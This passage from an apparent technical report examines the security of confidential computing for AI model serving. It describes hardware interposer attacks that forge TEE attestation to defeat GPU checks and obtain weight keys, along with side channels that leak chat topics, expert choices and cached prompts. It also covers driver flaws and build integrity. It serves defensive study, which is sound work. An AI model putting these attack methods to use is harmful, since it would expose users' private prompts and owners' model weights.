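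### Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail

| Attack | Memory type | Method | Main result | Equipment cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Redirects addresses | Access to SGX memory, false SEV-SNP reports | Under 50 euros |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Records traffic | SGX report-signing key | About $1,000 |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Records traffic | Intel key that certifies report-signing keys | Under $1,000 |

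Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM. Intel and AMD had responded to the group's 2024 attack, BadRAM, with software fixes that check at start-up that no two addresses lead to the same place in memory. Battering RAM's interposer leaves addresses unchanged during that check and redirects them later. The processor doesn't detect that an encrypted block has been moved or replaced with an older copy.

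Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) explains how the researchers used this. On Intel servers, they placed a victim's encrypted data inside their own SGX enclave, and the processor decrypted it. On AMD servers, they recorded the encrypted hash of a legitimate virtual machine and substituted it while a malicious machine was starting. AMD's security processor then attested that the malicious machine was legitimate.

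WireTap, a passive attack from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, uses a dictionary of ciphertexts to extract the key with which an SGX server signs its attestation reports. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the researchers as saying that an attacker could then pass off unprotected code as code running on genuine SGX hardware.

Both attacks worked only on DDR4, an older type of memory. On 22 October 2025, Keysight wrote that they did not directly apply to DDR5 or to Intel's TDX. Six days later, the WireTap team published TEE.fail, which works on DDR5 servers with TDX. Earlier research had put the cost of equipment for such an attack at about $170,000, and some companies selling TEE-based services had argued that physical attacks required expensive laboratories. The TEE.fail team built its equipment for under $1,000 with second-hand parts and basic soldering.

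TEE.fail also recovered a more powerful key than WireTap did. Intel certifies a Provisioning Certification Key for each server processor, and that key certifies the keys that sign reports. With it, the researchers could create their own signing keys and forge any SGX or TDX report. The server they attacked had Intel's fully trusted "UpToDate" status. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, they extracted signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine. AMD had added a feature that hides ciphertext from the hypervisor, but it has no effect on the interposer, which reads the memory connection directly.

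The attacker must also control the host's operating system, but an operator already does. Each Intel server has different keys, so a theft exposes the identity of only one processor. But Keysight points out that a verifier can't tell whether a stolen key signed a particular report. Until Intel revokes the key, the thief can use it to vouch for any number of unprotected machines.

### How the attack reached NVIDIA's GPUs

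TEE.fail got past NVIDIA's attestation without breaking into a GPU. Chuang and colleagues tested dstack, Phala's software for running applications inside TDX, which can also check an attached NVIDIA GPU. They used their stolen Intel key to sign a report for a protected virtual machine that didn't exist. When the client asked for evidence about the GPU, they supplied a valid report from a GPU in a different computer. This let them run a language model front end that passed NVIDIA's attestation even though it had no TEE protection.

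The GPU's memory and keys stayed secret, but the client had only the forged CPU report to link that GPU to the server. Putting a hash of the GPU report inside the CPU report wouldn't have stopped the attack, because someone who can forge the CPU report can insert any hash. A useful defence would need evidence that the attacker couldn't produce with the CPU's key, such as proof that the GPU itself held the key to the user's connection.

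The same weakness affects applications outside AI. The researchers showed that a dishonest operator of BuilderNet, which assembles blocks for the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, could read secret configuration data and trade ahead of other users without detection. They also recovered a private key directly from an enclave belonging to Secret Network, another blockchain, and used it to obtain the master key for the whole network. The second attack didn't need a forged report. It suggests that an attacker could also target the temporary key that a model server uses to receive the key to its weights.

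### What the vendors exclude

Intel's technical paper describes how well its memory encryption protects against a physical attacker. An optional integrity mode adds a short tag to each 64-byte line of memory.

| Protection | Standard mode | Integrity mode |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Partial | Partial |
| Integrity | No | Partial |
| Freshness | No | No |

"Partial" secrecy means that the encryption protects against someone who sees each ciphertext only once, such as a thief who removes a memory module, but not against someone who watches the data change. Intel published these limits in 2021, so the exclusion predates the attacks. In its response to WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel (2025) wrote that it would not issue a CVE, the standard public record of a security vulnerability. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel wrote that the later attack didn't change its position. In *Compromising Trusted Execution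 Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD likewise wrote that it plans no mitigations because the attacks are physical.

NVIDIA is less clear about which physical attacks it protects against. Nertney and Mandakolathur list "protection against basic physical attacks" among the main goals of the company's confidential computing, and explain that interposers on connections "such as PCIe and DDR memory" must not leak data or code. They exclude "sophisticated physical attacks" but don't define the boundary between the two.

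A device that a hobbyist can build for under $1,000 is basic under any ordinary reading of the word. DDR is also the type of memory that TEE.fail targets. That memory belongs to the host, so NVIDIA doesn't control it and relies on Intel or AMD to protect it, but both companies exclude this attack from the threats they defend against. NVIDIA can meet its goal for PCIe, where its GPUs use encryption that changes with every message, but a complete system can't currently meet it for the CPU's memory.

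Researchers building on these products usually accept the same exclusion. *PAL\*M*, for example, excludes memory interposers and the physical swapping of GPUs from its threat model. This is a sensible way to study software, but a formal argument or benchmark from such a project is not evidence of security against an operator who tampers with the hardware.

### Are guarded data centres enough?

The usual defence of excluding physical attacks is that confidential servers belong in data centres with guards, cameras and locked racks. This is a good argument for private prompts on a large cloud if the cloud company values its reputation more than anything it could steal, as Rezabek and colleagues assume. A rogue technician would have to install a device without colleagues noticing and also take control of the host's software, which is more trouble than most prompts are worth.

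The argument does not hold when the operator is an unknown company selling cheap inference. A server with eight data-centre GPUs costs several hundred thousand dollars, so the equipment for TEE.fail adds well under 1% to the price. The attack also does not damage the GPUs. Once the operator has a key, it can use the same forged identity for every customer and collect all their prompts.

Guards only partly protect weights that a state wants to steal, because a spy agency could obtain them without entering the guarded building. It could buy an Intel server, extract a key from it in its own laboratory, and use that key to forge a CPU report. If the agency had also stolen the encrypted weights over the network, it could present the forged report and a borrowed GPU report to the model owner's key broker. The broker would release the decryption key if it accepted any genuine Intel processor with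 approved software.

A model owner can close this route by releasing keys only to processors on its own list, so the agency would have to tamper with a listed machine. KU Leuven mentions data-centre maintenance staff and large-scale government surveillance as realistic ways to get access, and warns that the attack leaves no trace. An interposer should still be much harder to install in a well-run facility than at home, because the owner can require two people at every repair and inspect the memory modules.

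But this relies on the building's security for the physical protection that RAND wanted in the TEE itself. Excluding physical attacks is therefore reasonable when the TEE is an additional layer of defence around valuable weights, but not when it must meet SL5 by itself.

### Stronger memory encryption

Changing the ciphertext on every write would stop the dictionary attacks. Intel's early SGX processors did this with version numbers, but on a server with a terabyte of memory, an 8-byte version number for every 64-byte block would take up 128 gigabytes.

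Intel's existing integrity mode avoids this overhead, though its tags leave less space for correcting ordinary memory errors. Intel says the mode gives extra protection against attacks that redirect addresses, such as Battering RAM. It can't stop WireTap or TEE.fail, because they don't change anything in memory. It also doesn't detect replay, and the security company Fortanix has separately reported a potential replay attack to Intel.

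Programs can protect their most sensitive data themselves by changing it on every write. A reader's comment under Schneier's article quotes a suggestion to store a 64-bit counter next to each 64 bits of data. This would double the data's size, which is fine for a cryptographic key but impractical for a model with hundreds of gigabytes of weights. Intel warns that adding a random value only once isn't enough, because the attacker can still build a dictionary, though it would have to be larger.

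Existing processors can't be completely fixed. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel said a microcode update could not change the encryption hardware. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, considers waiting for a robust hardware solution unrealistic, partly because performance concerns helped lead Intel to discontinue the consumer version of SGX that resisted these attacks.

An attacker with an interposer on the CPU's memory would also learn much less if the accelerator itself obtained the decryption key, as in the arrangement that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe.

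### Proving who controls the machine

Several schemes let a remote user check that a processor belongs to an organisation they trust to guard it. All rely on an identity that an attacker can't transfer to another machine.

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Supported TEEs | What exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD VLEK | AMD, for registered cloud companies | SEV-SNP | A feature of AMD's processors |
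| Intel POE | The owner or another issuer | SGX, TDX | Intel software and a draft standard |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP, Arm CCA | Open-source prototype |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | The cloud company, through a TPM | TDX | Prototype on Google Cloud |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several organisations together | Machines listed by chip identity | Shared registry |

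In Sakurai's design, an organisation reads the permanent identity of each of its processors and signs a certificate for that identity. The user checks the normal attestation report, then compares the processor's identity with the certificate. A forged report from a TEE.fail attacker would fail this check because the vendor's certificate ties the stolen key to the attacker's own processor. The extra check took about five milliseconds. Rezabek and colleagues' TPM-based design takes several hundred, according to Sakurai, although a user would hardly notice that delay once per connection.

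The Proof of Cloud Alliance requires stronger evidence before it registers a machine. Its methods include visits by members and electronic tags that reveal tampering, and adding a machine requires a majority vote. This takes much more work than issuing a certificate, but it suits users who don't trust any single organisation. A company guarding its own weights needs the vote less.

These certificates are only as reliable as the organisation's records. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE) state who owns a server, not where it is. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) recommends short validity periods, but Intel's software defaults to five years. If an owner sold a server after one year and nobody revoked the endorsement, it could remain valid for another four. Sakurai includes a revocation list for machines that an organisation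 sells or retires.

New servers also pose a risk, because someone could extract a key during shipping and use it after the machine has joined the approved list. Sakurai suggests that organisations reset the relevant identity data when they install a machine, using a feature Intel provides for SGX. The schemes apply to CPUs, so the trusted software on the CPU must still check the GPU.

Some attacks on keys are a more serious problem because they don't require physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors. The researchers ran their own code on AMD's security processor, then used flaws in the circuit that guards its permanent secrets to extract the seed for its attestation keys. An intruder could do this to a server in a locked data centre. Reports signed with the stolen key would carry the identity of an approved machine,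 so checking them against a list of trusted processors wouldn't reveal the attack. Sakurai's design assumes that keys don't leak in this way.

Network delay can provide a rougher check of location. Signals can't travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers a challenge within a one-millisecond round trip must be within 150 kilometres of the challenger. This could show a regulator that a chip hasn't moved to another continent, but it can't distinguish a guarded data centre from a nearby warehouse. An attacker with a stolen key could also answer from the expected location while running the chip somewhere else.

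### Tamper-evident enclosures

A physical enclosure could protect a machine even when its owner is the attacker. A tamper-evident enclosure shows a visiting inspector that someone has opened it, while a tamper-responding one erases the keys inside when its sensors detect an attack. Banks already protect cryptographic keys with small computers called hardware security modules, some of which have tamper-responding enclosures. A remote user can't see a damaged seal, so they need a sensor whose result appears in an attestation report.

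The 2025 proposals for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) would apply this idea to AI accelerators. They combine a secure enclosure with an auditable processor that monitors the accelerator and checks whether its use follows agreed rules. Their main purpose is to let developers or governments prove claims about AI computing to one another, but the enclosure could also make the connections around the accelerator harder to reach.

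To stop an attack like TEE.fail, the enclosure would have to cover the CPU and its memory modules too, or the accelerator would have to work without trusting them. An enclosure is much harder to build around a large AI server than around a bank's security module. A single modern accelerator can use a kilowatt, and the enclosure needs openings for power, cooling and network cables. Each opening gives an attacker a possible way past the sensors.

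Repairs and false alarms would also be a problem. If each accelerator's enclosure raised one false alarm every hundred years, a cluster of 100,000 accelerators would have nearly three a day, and each could erase keys and interrupt a training run. Technicians would need a way to replace a broken part and restore trust in the machine, but a state could try to use that procedure to install a compromised part.

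FlexHEG is still mostly a set of designs, and no major chip maker seems to sell a large AI accelerator in a tamper-responding enclosure. For now, a model owner who wants protection against physical tampering has to rely on locked racks, seals and regular inspections.

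## Side channels in model serving

An attacker doesn't always need a stolen key or an interposer. A side channel leaks information through timing, size, power use or memory access patterns instead of through the data itself. Chat assistants offer a simple example, because they usually stream an answer a few tokens at a time and encrypt each piece separately. The encryption hides the text but not its length:

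size of encrypted piece = size of text + a constant

Someone watching the network can see the length of each piece of a streamed response and the time between pieces. Serving the model from a TEE makes the keys safer but doesn't change the sizes of the pieces or when they leave.

### Guessing the topic of an encrypted chat

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether these patterns reveal a conversation's topic. They had a language model write 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering, which they chose as a sensitive topic. They sent each version 100 times to 28 commercial models, along with about 11,700 unrelated questions from Quora. Then they trained classifiers to recognise the topic from the sizes and timing of the encrypted replies, and tested them on versions held back from training.

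The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the models, on a scale where 100% means perfect separation and guessing scores about 50%. The lowest score was 71%, for one of Amazon's models. This required only the view of the network that an internet provider or the owner of a café's Wi-Fi has, not access to a server.

False alarms matter a great deal to anyone scanning a whole country's traffic. McDonald and Bar Or projected that, with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one on the target topic, an observer could find a fifth of the target conversations on 17 models with no false alarms. This projection is uncertain because their figures imply that each test included only about 2,300 unrelated questions, and one false alarm among those would have cut the projected precision from 100% to below 5%. The attack is a greater threat to someone already under suspicion, because an observer can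 combine evidence from many of that person's conversations.

The researchers began warning providers in June 2025. By November, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft had deployed fixes, while some others had declined to or had not replied. OpenAI and Microsoft add a string of random length to each piece of the answer. This padding lowered the score for GPT-4o mini on Microsoft's cloud from 97.5% to 92.9%. Sending five tokens at a time lowered the score for OpenAI's own version of the model from 98.2% to 94.8%, though it worked much better for most of the other models tested. Fake packets helped about as much as padding but doubled or tripled the traffic. McDonald and Bar Or think the padding probably makes the attack impractical with current techniques.

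A service could also send the whole answer at once, which *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) lists among the defences against timing attacks. But at 50 tokens a second, a user would wait ten seconds to see the first word of a 500-token answer. A private inference service has to apply any of these defences inside the TEE, because if the operator's front end adds the padding, the operator has already seen the original sizes.

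### Signals from shared hardware

Other attackers watch the hardware, either from a neighbouring program or as the operator. The GPU attacks described below all ran with confidential computing off, some on chips too old to support it.

*NVBleed* (Zhang, Marquez and colleagues, 2025) showed that a program on one GPU can detect another program's NVLink traffic from the delays it causes. NVIDIA's performance counters revealed more, because some of them added up the traffic of everyone using a link. The counters let the researchers identify which of 18 applications was running, with an F1 score (which penalises both misses and false alarms) of up to 97.8%. On Google Cloud, an attacker could regain access to the counters by installing an older driver in their own virtual machine, then tell which 3D character a neighbour's machine was drawing, with a score above 88%.

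These tests used P100 and V100 GPUs, which are older than Hopper. Confidential mode turns the counters off, and Hopper's eight-GPU mode gives every NVLink connection in the server to one customer, so neither attack should work there. If an operator divided a Blackwell server between two customers, encryption would hide the contents of their NVLink traffic but not any delays. Nobody seems to have tested whether either customer could measure them.

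Customers with separate GPUs may still share the host's memory. Song, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, ran a program on one GPU that repeatedly read its own data from host memory. The reads took slightly longer while another GPU was writing there. The victim was a language model that kept part of its data in host memory, so the slowdown lasted as long as the model generated text. The attacker could use this to estimate each answer's length, with a correlation of 0.99, but on about a third of attempts the program failed to separate one request from the next. For models that refuse briefly, the attacker could sometimes also detect a refusal.

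NVIDIA's current confidential mode may block this attack by accident. The signal depends on how many different pages of host memory the GPU accesses. It disappeared when the GPU used an ordinary bounce buffer, which reuses the same few pages. TDISP would let the GPU write directly to the virtual machine's memory, which could bring the leak back.

Two cooperating programs could also send messages through this channel at 20 bits a second. At that rate, malicious code inside a TEE would need more than 12,000 years to leak a trillion-byte model, but only 13 seconds to leak the 256-bit key that decrypts it.

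### Power and memory access

An operator can measure a GPU's power use with a meter on the cable, or its electromagnetic signals with a nearby antenna. Wang and Oswald write that GPUs tend to give off more observable signals than CPUs because they use more power and move more data. Attackers have long used power measurements to extract cryptographic keys from small devices, but a large GPU's signal is much harder to interpret because the GPU performs thousands of operations at once. Gu and colleagues cite a 2022 study of electromagnetic leaks from NVIDIA GPUs. There is little published evidence on data-centre GPUs running language models, and none of it appears to come from a GPU in confidential mode.

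Memory access patterns can leak even when the memory is encrypted. Attackers who controlled the operating system of an SGX machine could make a program's memory pages unavailable, then see which ones it tried to access. Tokenisation is an obvious target for such an attack because the program looks up each fragment of text in a table. The paper *OTRO* proposes a way to hide those lookups. The operator has less control over a GPU in confidential mode because the driver inside the virtual machine manages the GPU's page tables.

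How much this protects a language model is unclear. According to *When Agents Handle Secrets*, nobody has systematically studied leaks inside TEEs from attention patterns, the KV cache or speculative decoding, in which a fast method drafts tokens for the main model to check.

### The choice of experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, the text determines which experts the model uses, so anyone who sees the choice of experts learns something about the text. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, measured how much. They used gpt-oss-20b, which has 24 layers and picks 4 of 32 experts in each layer for every token. The number of possible choices gives an upper limit on the information in one token's choices:

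24 × log₂(number of ways to pick 4 of 32) ≈ 363 bits

The actual amount is lower because the layers' choices are related. The researchers estimated it to be at most 206 bits. Identifying one token in the model's vocabulary of about 201,000 takes fewer than 18 bits. A decoder trained on 100 million tokens of text and the matching choices recovered 91.2% of the tokens in short passages it had not seen.

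Nuriyev and Kulp started with a perfect record of the choices, which a real attacker would have to obtain. Ding, Xu and colleagues (2025) obtained a rougher record in *MoEcho* from an RTX A6000, a workstation GPU without a confidential mode. The attacker ran a program on the same GPU and shared the victim's model library, and one of the two GPU methods also used performance counters. In tests on CPUs and GPUs, the researchers inferred patients' private details from health records with 99.8% success and reconstructed 92.8% of the model's responses.

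Turning off the counters would block one of those methods, but not attacks that rely on timing. *PolicySniff* (Fu, Shao and colleagues, 2026) found that someone sharing an A100 with a mixture-of-experts model could time their own work and, from that alone, tell which of two known candidates the model was using as its hidden prompt. Padding suppressed the signal but added some overhead. NVIDIA's rule against sharing a confidential GPU should stop other users of the GPU from carrying out either attack.

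When a large model's experts sit on different GPUs, the operator might be able to tell which experts are busy from a power meter on each GPU, without sharing the GPUs. Serving many users at once would blur this signal. If 32 users each generate one token, and each token picks 4 of 32 experts at random, a given expert is idle only about 1.4% of the time, so the operator would see nearly all of them busy. A customer who rents a whole server for one conversation would not have this protection.

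### Leaks between users of one service

Some attacks need only an ordinary account. Many prompts begin with the same text, such as an app's instructions or a long document, so serving software saves the KV cache for that text and reuses it when another prompt starts the same way. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) reports that on an A100, a small model produced its first token in about 22% of the usual time when the prompt was cached. The sender can tell from the faster reply that someone has already submitted the same text.

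*Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) explains how an attacker can guess a private prompt piece by piece by timing replies. Suppose a hospital's prompts all begin with the same template, followed by a diagnosis. The attacker sends the template with one possible diagnosis after another, and the one that gets a fast reply is probably in the cache. The attacker then keeps that diagnosis and guesses the next word. If a secret has five words with 100 plausible options each, there are ten billion combinations, but guessing one word at a time takes at most 500 attempts. The attack is harder when the software caches text in large blocks, because the attacker must guess a whole block correctly to get a fast reply.

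This was possible on commercial services. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025) detected caching at 8 of 17 providers, 7 of which shared the cache among all their users. *Isonomy* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) reports that providers have since restricted sharing to a single account. But a reseller may send thousands of people's prompts through one account, and someone with a stolen account key could probe the account owner's prompts.

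Sun and Xiao also checked whether users of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Gemini services could detect one another's workload. They sent either a very long prompt or a short one and tried to infer which from the response times of other requests sent around the same time. They couldn't distinguish the two above measurement noise. This is reassuring for large services, but a small private inference company may run a model on a single server, and attacks of this kind have worked in laboratories.

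Processing several users' requests in one batch can leak prompts even without timing measurements. In some mixture-of-experts models, each expert selects a limited number of tokens from the whole batch, so a victim's token can displace an attacker's and change the attacker's output. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts*, used this to recover entire prompts from a two-layer version of Mixtral, with about 100 queries per token. The attack depends on this form of routing, which gpt-oss and DeepSeek's models don't use because they select experts for each token instead.

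A TEE doesn't stop cache guessing or batch attacks, because the attacker is a legitimate user whose requests run inside the TEE alongside the victim's.

Moving KV caches between machines also gives the operator some information. A cache's size is proportional to the length of the conversation, so with Llama 3.1 70B, an encrypted transfer of 3.3 gigabytes means about 10,000 tokens. The operator could already estimate that from the size of the encrypted prompt. The timing of transfers may reveal more, because it could show when a user returns to an old conversation. A neighbour probably learns less. Song and colleagues tested a standard system that moves KV caches to host memory. Under four kinds of load, their program couldn't detect when the model was active.

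### What it costs to hide a cache hit

The simplest defence is to give each user or account a separate cache, but the GPU must then process the same text again for each cache. Yan and Zhang found that this kind of isolation increased the typical wait for the first token by about 45% on a 14-billion-parameter model under moderate load.

Sun and Xiao instead let all users share one cache but delay any reply that was sped up by another user's prompt. The server estimates when the reply would have been ready without the cache and holds it until about then. Meanwhile, the GPU can work on other requests. Sun and Xiao compared this policy with others on eight copies of a model. In the table, an advantage of 0 means that an attacker can only guess whether a prompt is in the cache, and 1 means that the attacker can tell with certainty.

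| Who can reuse a cached prompt | What an attacker can detect | Throughput |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Any user's prompts (advantage up to 0.98) | 100% |
| The same account only | Prompts in the same account | 94.5% |
| Everyone, with delayed replies | Almost nothing (advantage at most 0.07) | 98.4% |

The delay recovers most of the lost throughput but does not shorten the user's wait, because an early reply would reveal that the prompt was cached. The server therefore holds back an answer it has already computed. In these tests, the delay added at most a quarter of a second to the 90th-percentile time to first token.

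### Who should prevent these leaks?

In NVIDIA's guide, Nertney and Mandakolathur explain how confidential mode restricts the management controller, the debugging port and the performance counters. They don't discuss power measurements, contention for host memory or the timing of cached prompts, and their lists of included and excluded threats don't make clear whether these are covered.

A chip maker can reasonably leave it to the application to prevent leaks through cached prompts and message sizes. NVIDIA can't know which users trust one another enough to share a cache, and a provider can fix these leaks without new hardware. Not protecting against leaks from contention inside the GPU is also defensible as long as only one customer uses each GPU.

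Leaks through power use and shared host memory are harder for the application to prevent. Song and colleagues found that placing customers on separate memory controllers reduced the delay an attacker could measure from 336 nanoseconds to 0.3. But the operator controls that placement, and a TEE is supposed to make trusting the operator unnecessary. The application could instead pad its host memory use to keep it constant. With 256 megabytes of padding, the attacker's accuracy fell from 96% to 47%, no better than chance, but the researchers didn't measure how much this would slow a real service.

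The defences for serving software have a different gap. Yan and Zhang assume a secure operating system or hypervisor and exclude hardware side channels, while Sun and Xiao trust the gateway that delays the replies. The operator of a private inference service may run that gateway, and would then see each reply before it is delayed. The gateway's timing controls would have to move inside the TEE, and neither team tested this.

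There is little direct evidence about side channels with confidential computing switched on, apart from Gu and colleagues' finding that transfer times on an H100 roughly indicate how much data is being transferred. Some of the missing tests would be fairly cheap. For example, Song and colleagues' attack needs no administrator access or special equipment, so researchers could repeat it by renting one GPU and running a model with confidential computing on another GPU in the same server.

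## The software that has to be trusted

An intruder who takes over a program inside the TEE can read data directly instead of inferring it from timing. The CPU decrypts memory for any code running in the confidential virtual machine, including the intruder's. If a bug in the serving program lets the sender of a malformed request run commands on the machine, those commands can read every prompt in memory and send them out over the service's normal network connection. The memory and the PCIe link stay encrypted throughout. A new attestation report would probably look normal too, because it mostly records what the machine started with.

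The software also has to withstand attacks from its own host. A program in a TEE depends on the host to carry its network traffic, for example when it looks up an internet address or contacts a key server. Few programmers write the code that reads the replies with a malicious host in mind. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that such a host could pose as the server and send back malformed data to trigger a bug in that code.

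### Inside the boundary

To serve a model in NVIDIA's confidential mode, a customer has to trust at least this software:

| Software | What it does | Source code |
|---|---|---|
| GPU firmware | Starts the chip, manages its memory, handles keys | Closed |
| CPU security firmware | Isolates the virtual machine | Partly public |
| NVIDIA's kernel driver | Sets up and controls the GPU | Public |
| CUDA libraries | Turn an application's requests into GPU work | Mostly closed |
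| Guest operating system, usually Linux | Runs everything in the virtual machine | Public |
| Serving program and its libraries, such as vLLM and PyTorch | Read prompts, run the model, return answers | Usually public |
| The provider's own code | Accounts, logging, safety filters | Varies |

Nobody seems to have published a total size for such a system, but the parts are large. The driver and the compiler in Mai and colleagues' prototype had about two million lines each. The Linux source code passed 40 million lines in 2025, though most of that is drivers that a virtual machine never loads. The security company Eclypsium says an AI server has dozens of components, hundreds of dependencies and thousands of binaries (compiled program files). That count includes parts of the server that a TEE excludes, and Eclypsium sells software that checks server components.

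A CPU can run a small program by itself, so Intel could design SGX for a few thousand lines of sensitive code. But a GPU needs a driver to manage it and a large set of libraries to produce efficient programs for it. Customers can also move existing applications into the TEE without changing them or fixing their bugs.

Gu and colleagues call the confidential virtual machine a critical part of the trusted computing base. It holds all the sensitive code and data before they go to the GPU, and it fully controls the GPU's configuration. An intruder in the virtual machine could try attacks that require access to the victim's GPU, such as injecting code into a running GPU program. NVIDIA's rule against sharing a GPU doesn't prevent these attacks, because the intruder is already inside the customer's virtual machine.

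To reduce the amount of software that has to be trusted, Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that providers start from an empty software package and add only the libraries the program needs, instead of starting from a standard Linux package. They also recommend limiting the outside services that the TEE may contact, which makes it harder for an intruder to get data out. However, a chat service still has to send answers to its users, and an intruder could pose as a user to receive data.

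### Flaws in NVIDIA's software

On 30 September 2026, NVIDIA disclosed 114 flaws in its GPU software, 98 of them in what it calls the display driver. According to Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026), these included flaws in the driver's kernel layer and in firmware, and NVIDIA rated 63 of the 98 as high severity. Some could let an attacker run code, gain extra privileges, or read or alter data.

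Despite the name, the "display driver" family also runs data-centre GPUs. But HardverFokusz.hu's *Kritikus Nvidia-frissítés érkezett régebbi GPU-khoz* (2026) describes the September fixes as an update for older cards, none newer than NVIDIA's Volta generation of 2017, so it is unclear how many of the flaws affect Hopper or Blackwell.

An earlier bulletin, from May, is easier to connect to confidential computing. It covered 14 flaws, and TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack* reports that the worst scored 8.8 out of 10 for severity. This was a use-after-free bug, in which a program keeps using memory after releasing it, when an attacker may have refilled it. The UAE Cyber Security Council lists driver series 570, 590 and 595 among those affected. Researchers and customers used all three in the confidential-mode tests described earlier, although attackers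 may not be able to reach the flaws in that mode.

Most driver flaws are useful only to someone who can already run a program on the machine. OSG (2026), a consortium for research computing, therefore told administrators to first patch shared GPUs and machines that run outsiders' programs. In a TEE, an intruder who has broken into one application could use a driver flaw to take over the whole virtual machine. The risk is lower for a chat service that runs only its own code than for one that lets AI agents write and run programs.

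The serving software needs patches as well. NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2026) for May announced a security update to TensorRT-LLM, the company's program for serving language models.

Firmware flaws are rarer in these bulletins but potentially worse, since the firmware enforces the GPU's isolation. In November 2025, NVIDIA fixed a critical firmware flaw in DGX Spark, its small desktop AI computer. The flaw could give a privileged user access to protected areas of the chip, according to the UAE Cyber Security Council. Although DGX Spark is not a data-centre GPU, the flaw is relevant because a TEE has to protect data from privileged users. GBHackers (2025) reports that another flaw, in GPU start-up firmware, could let a cloud customer disable the card. TEEs are not designed to prevent that kind of attack.

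Some serious flaws lie outside the boundary and strengthen the case for a TEE. The worst one in September scored 9.9 and affected the software that lets several virtual machines share a GPU, a kind of sharing that confidential mode doesn't allow. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes how the company's researchers found 18 flaws in the firmware of data-centre management controllers and built nine working exploits. A working TEE should keep prompts and weights secret even from someone who has taken over such a controller.

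The number of flaws in a bulletin is a poor measure of security. A jump from 14 to 114 could mean that NVIDIA's code got worse, or that more people were looking for flaws. It does show that many flaws remained in code customers had used for years.

### Why outsiders struggle to inspect it

Gu and colleagues found NVIDIA's system hard to study because it lacks public specifications, has closed components and is complex. NVIDIA has published little about the GPU's security processors, so they relied partly on its patents. NVIDIA worded these broadly to cover many designs, so a reader can't be sure which one the chip uses.

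NVIDIA has published the source code for its attestation tools, nvTrust, and for its kernel driver, including the part that manages unified virtual memory. Most of the other software is either inside the GPU or available only as binaries.

The open driver also reveals less than its size suggests, because much of the work of managing the GPU happens in the GSP's closed firmware. The driver's source shows which requests it sends to the firmware, but not how the firmware carries them out.

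The design is complex because NVIDIA kept its older data paths for compatibility and protected each one separately. A simpler design would be easier to check, but customers would have had to rewrite working software. NVIDIA's choice probably explains much of the technology's adoption, but it also leaves more places for mistakes.

### Who builds the program?

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to share the source code of the program that runs inside the TEE. The model owner and the operator can own it jointly, so that the model owner checks that it doesn't leak weights and the operator checks that it doesn't leak customers' data. Users then have to rely on the operator's check. If the source is open to everyone, users can also inspect it themselves or pay someone to do so.

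But the TEE runs a compiled binary, so reading the source code isn't enough. Even if the parties trust whoever compiles the code, a hacker could break into the computer that compiles it and add malicious code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 talk which showed that build tools for SGX programs arrived over an unencrypted web connection. An attacker on the network could have replaced them with versions that altered every program a developer built.

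The best solution is a reproducible build. One party compiles the program and publishes the result, and the others compile the same source themselves and check that the files match. It then doesn't matter who built the published copy. Two builds of the same source often differ because the tools record the time or one build downloads a newer version of a library. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that every step has to be reproducible, from compiling the program to packaging it for the TEE. Comparing builds won't detect a corrupted compiler if everyone uses the same one, because their results will still match.

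If a build isn't reproducible, experts can compare binaries with a tool such as BinDiff, which matches the functions in two compiled programs and highlights the differences. This takes skill and can miss a subtle change. A third option is to use a program that an independent organisation has built and checked, but then everyone has to trust that organisation.

None of this reveals the source code of NVIDIA's closed software. A reproducible package that contains CUDA libraries proves that everyone received the same files from NVIDIA, but it doesn't show how those files behave.

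A provider could also publish harmless software but run a different version for one customer. A public log of releases makes this hard to hide. The log stores the hash of each release in a hash tree, so nobody can remove or change an entry without being detected. The customer's app won't send a prompt to software that isn't in the log. Apple uses such a log for Private Cloud Compute. The provider can still release malicious code, but only by adding it to the log, where anyone can notice it.

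Old releases stay in the log, which creates another risk. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attacker who starts a retired version with a known flaw, passes attestation and obtains the key to the weights. The attacker then uses the flaw to run code inside the TEE and steal the weights. Apps and key servers therefore have to refuse retired software, just as they refuse outdated firmware.

Formal verification offers much stronger evidence. It is a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification for every possible input, whereas testing covers only the inputs somebody tried. A well-known example is seL4, an operating system kernel of about 10,000 lines. Proofs for small, critical parts of a GPU's firmware seem feasible, but outsiders can't produce them because they have neither the source code nor a specification to check it against.

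According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND recommends that the owner of a model that needs SL5 employ experts to search for unknown flaws in everything that protects the weights. An AI company can afford to do this, and it could start now by analysing the binaries.

### Changing a model while it runs

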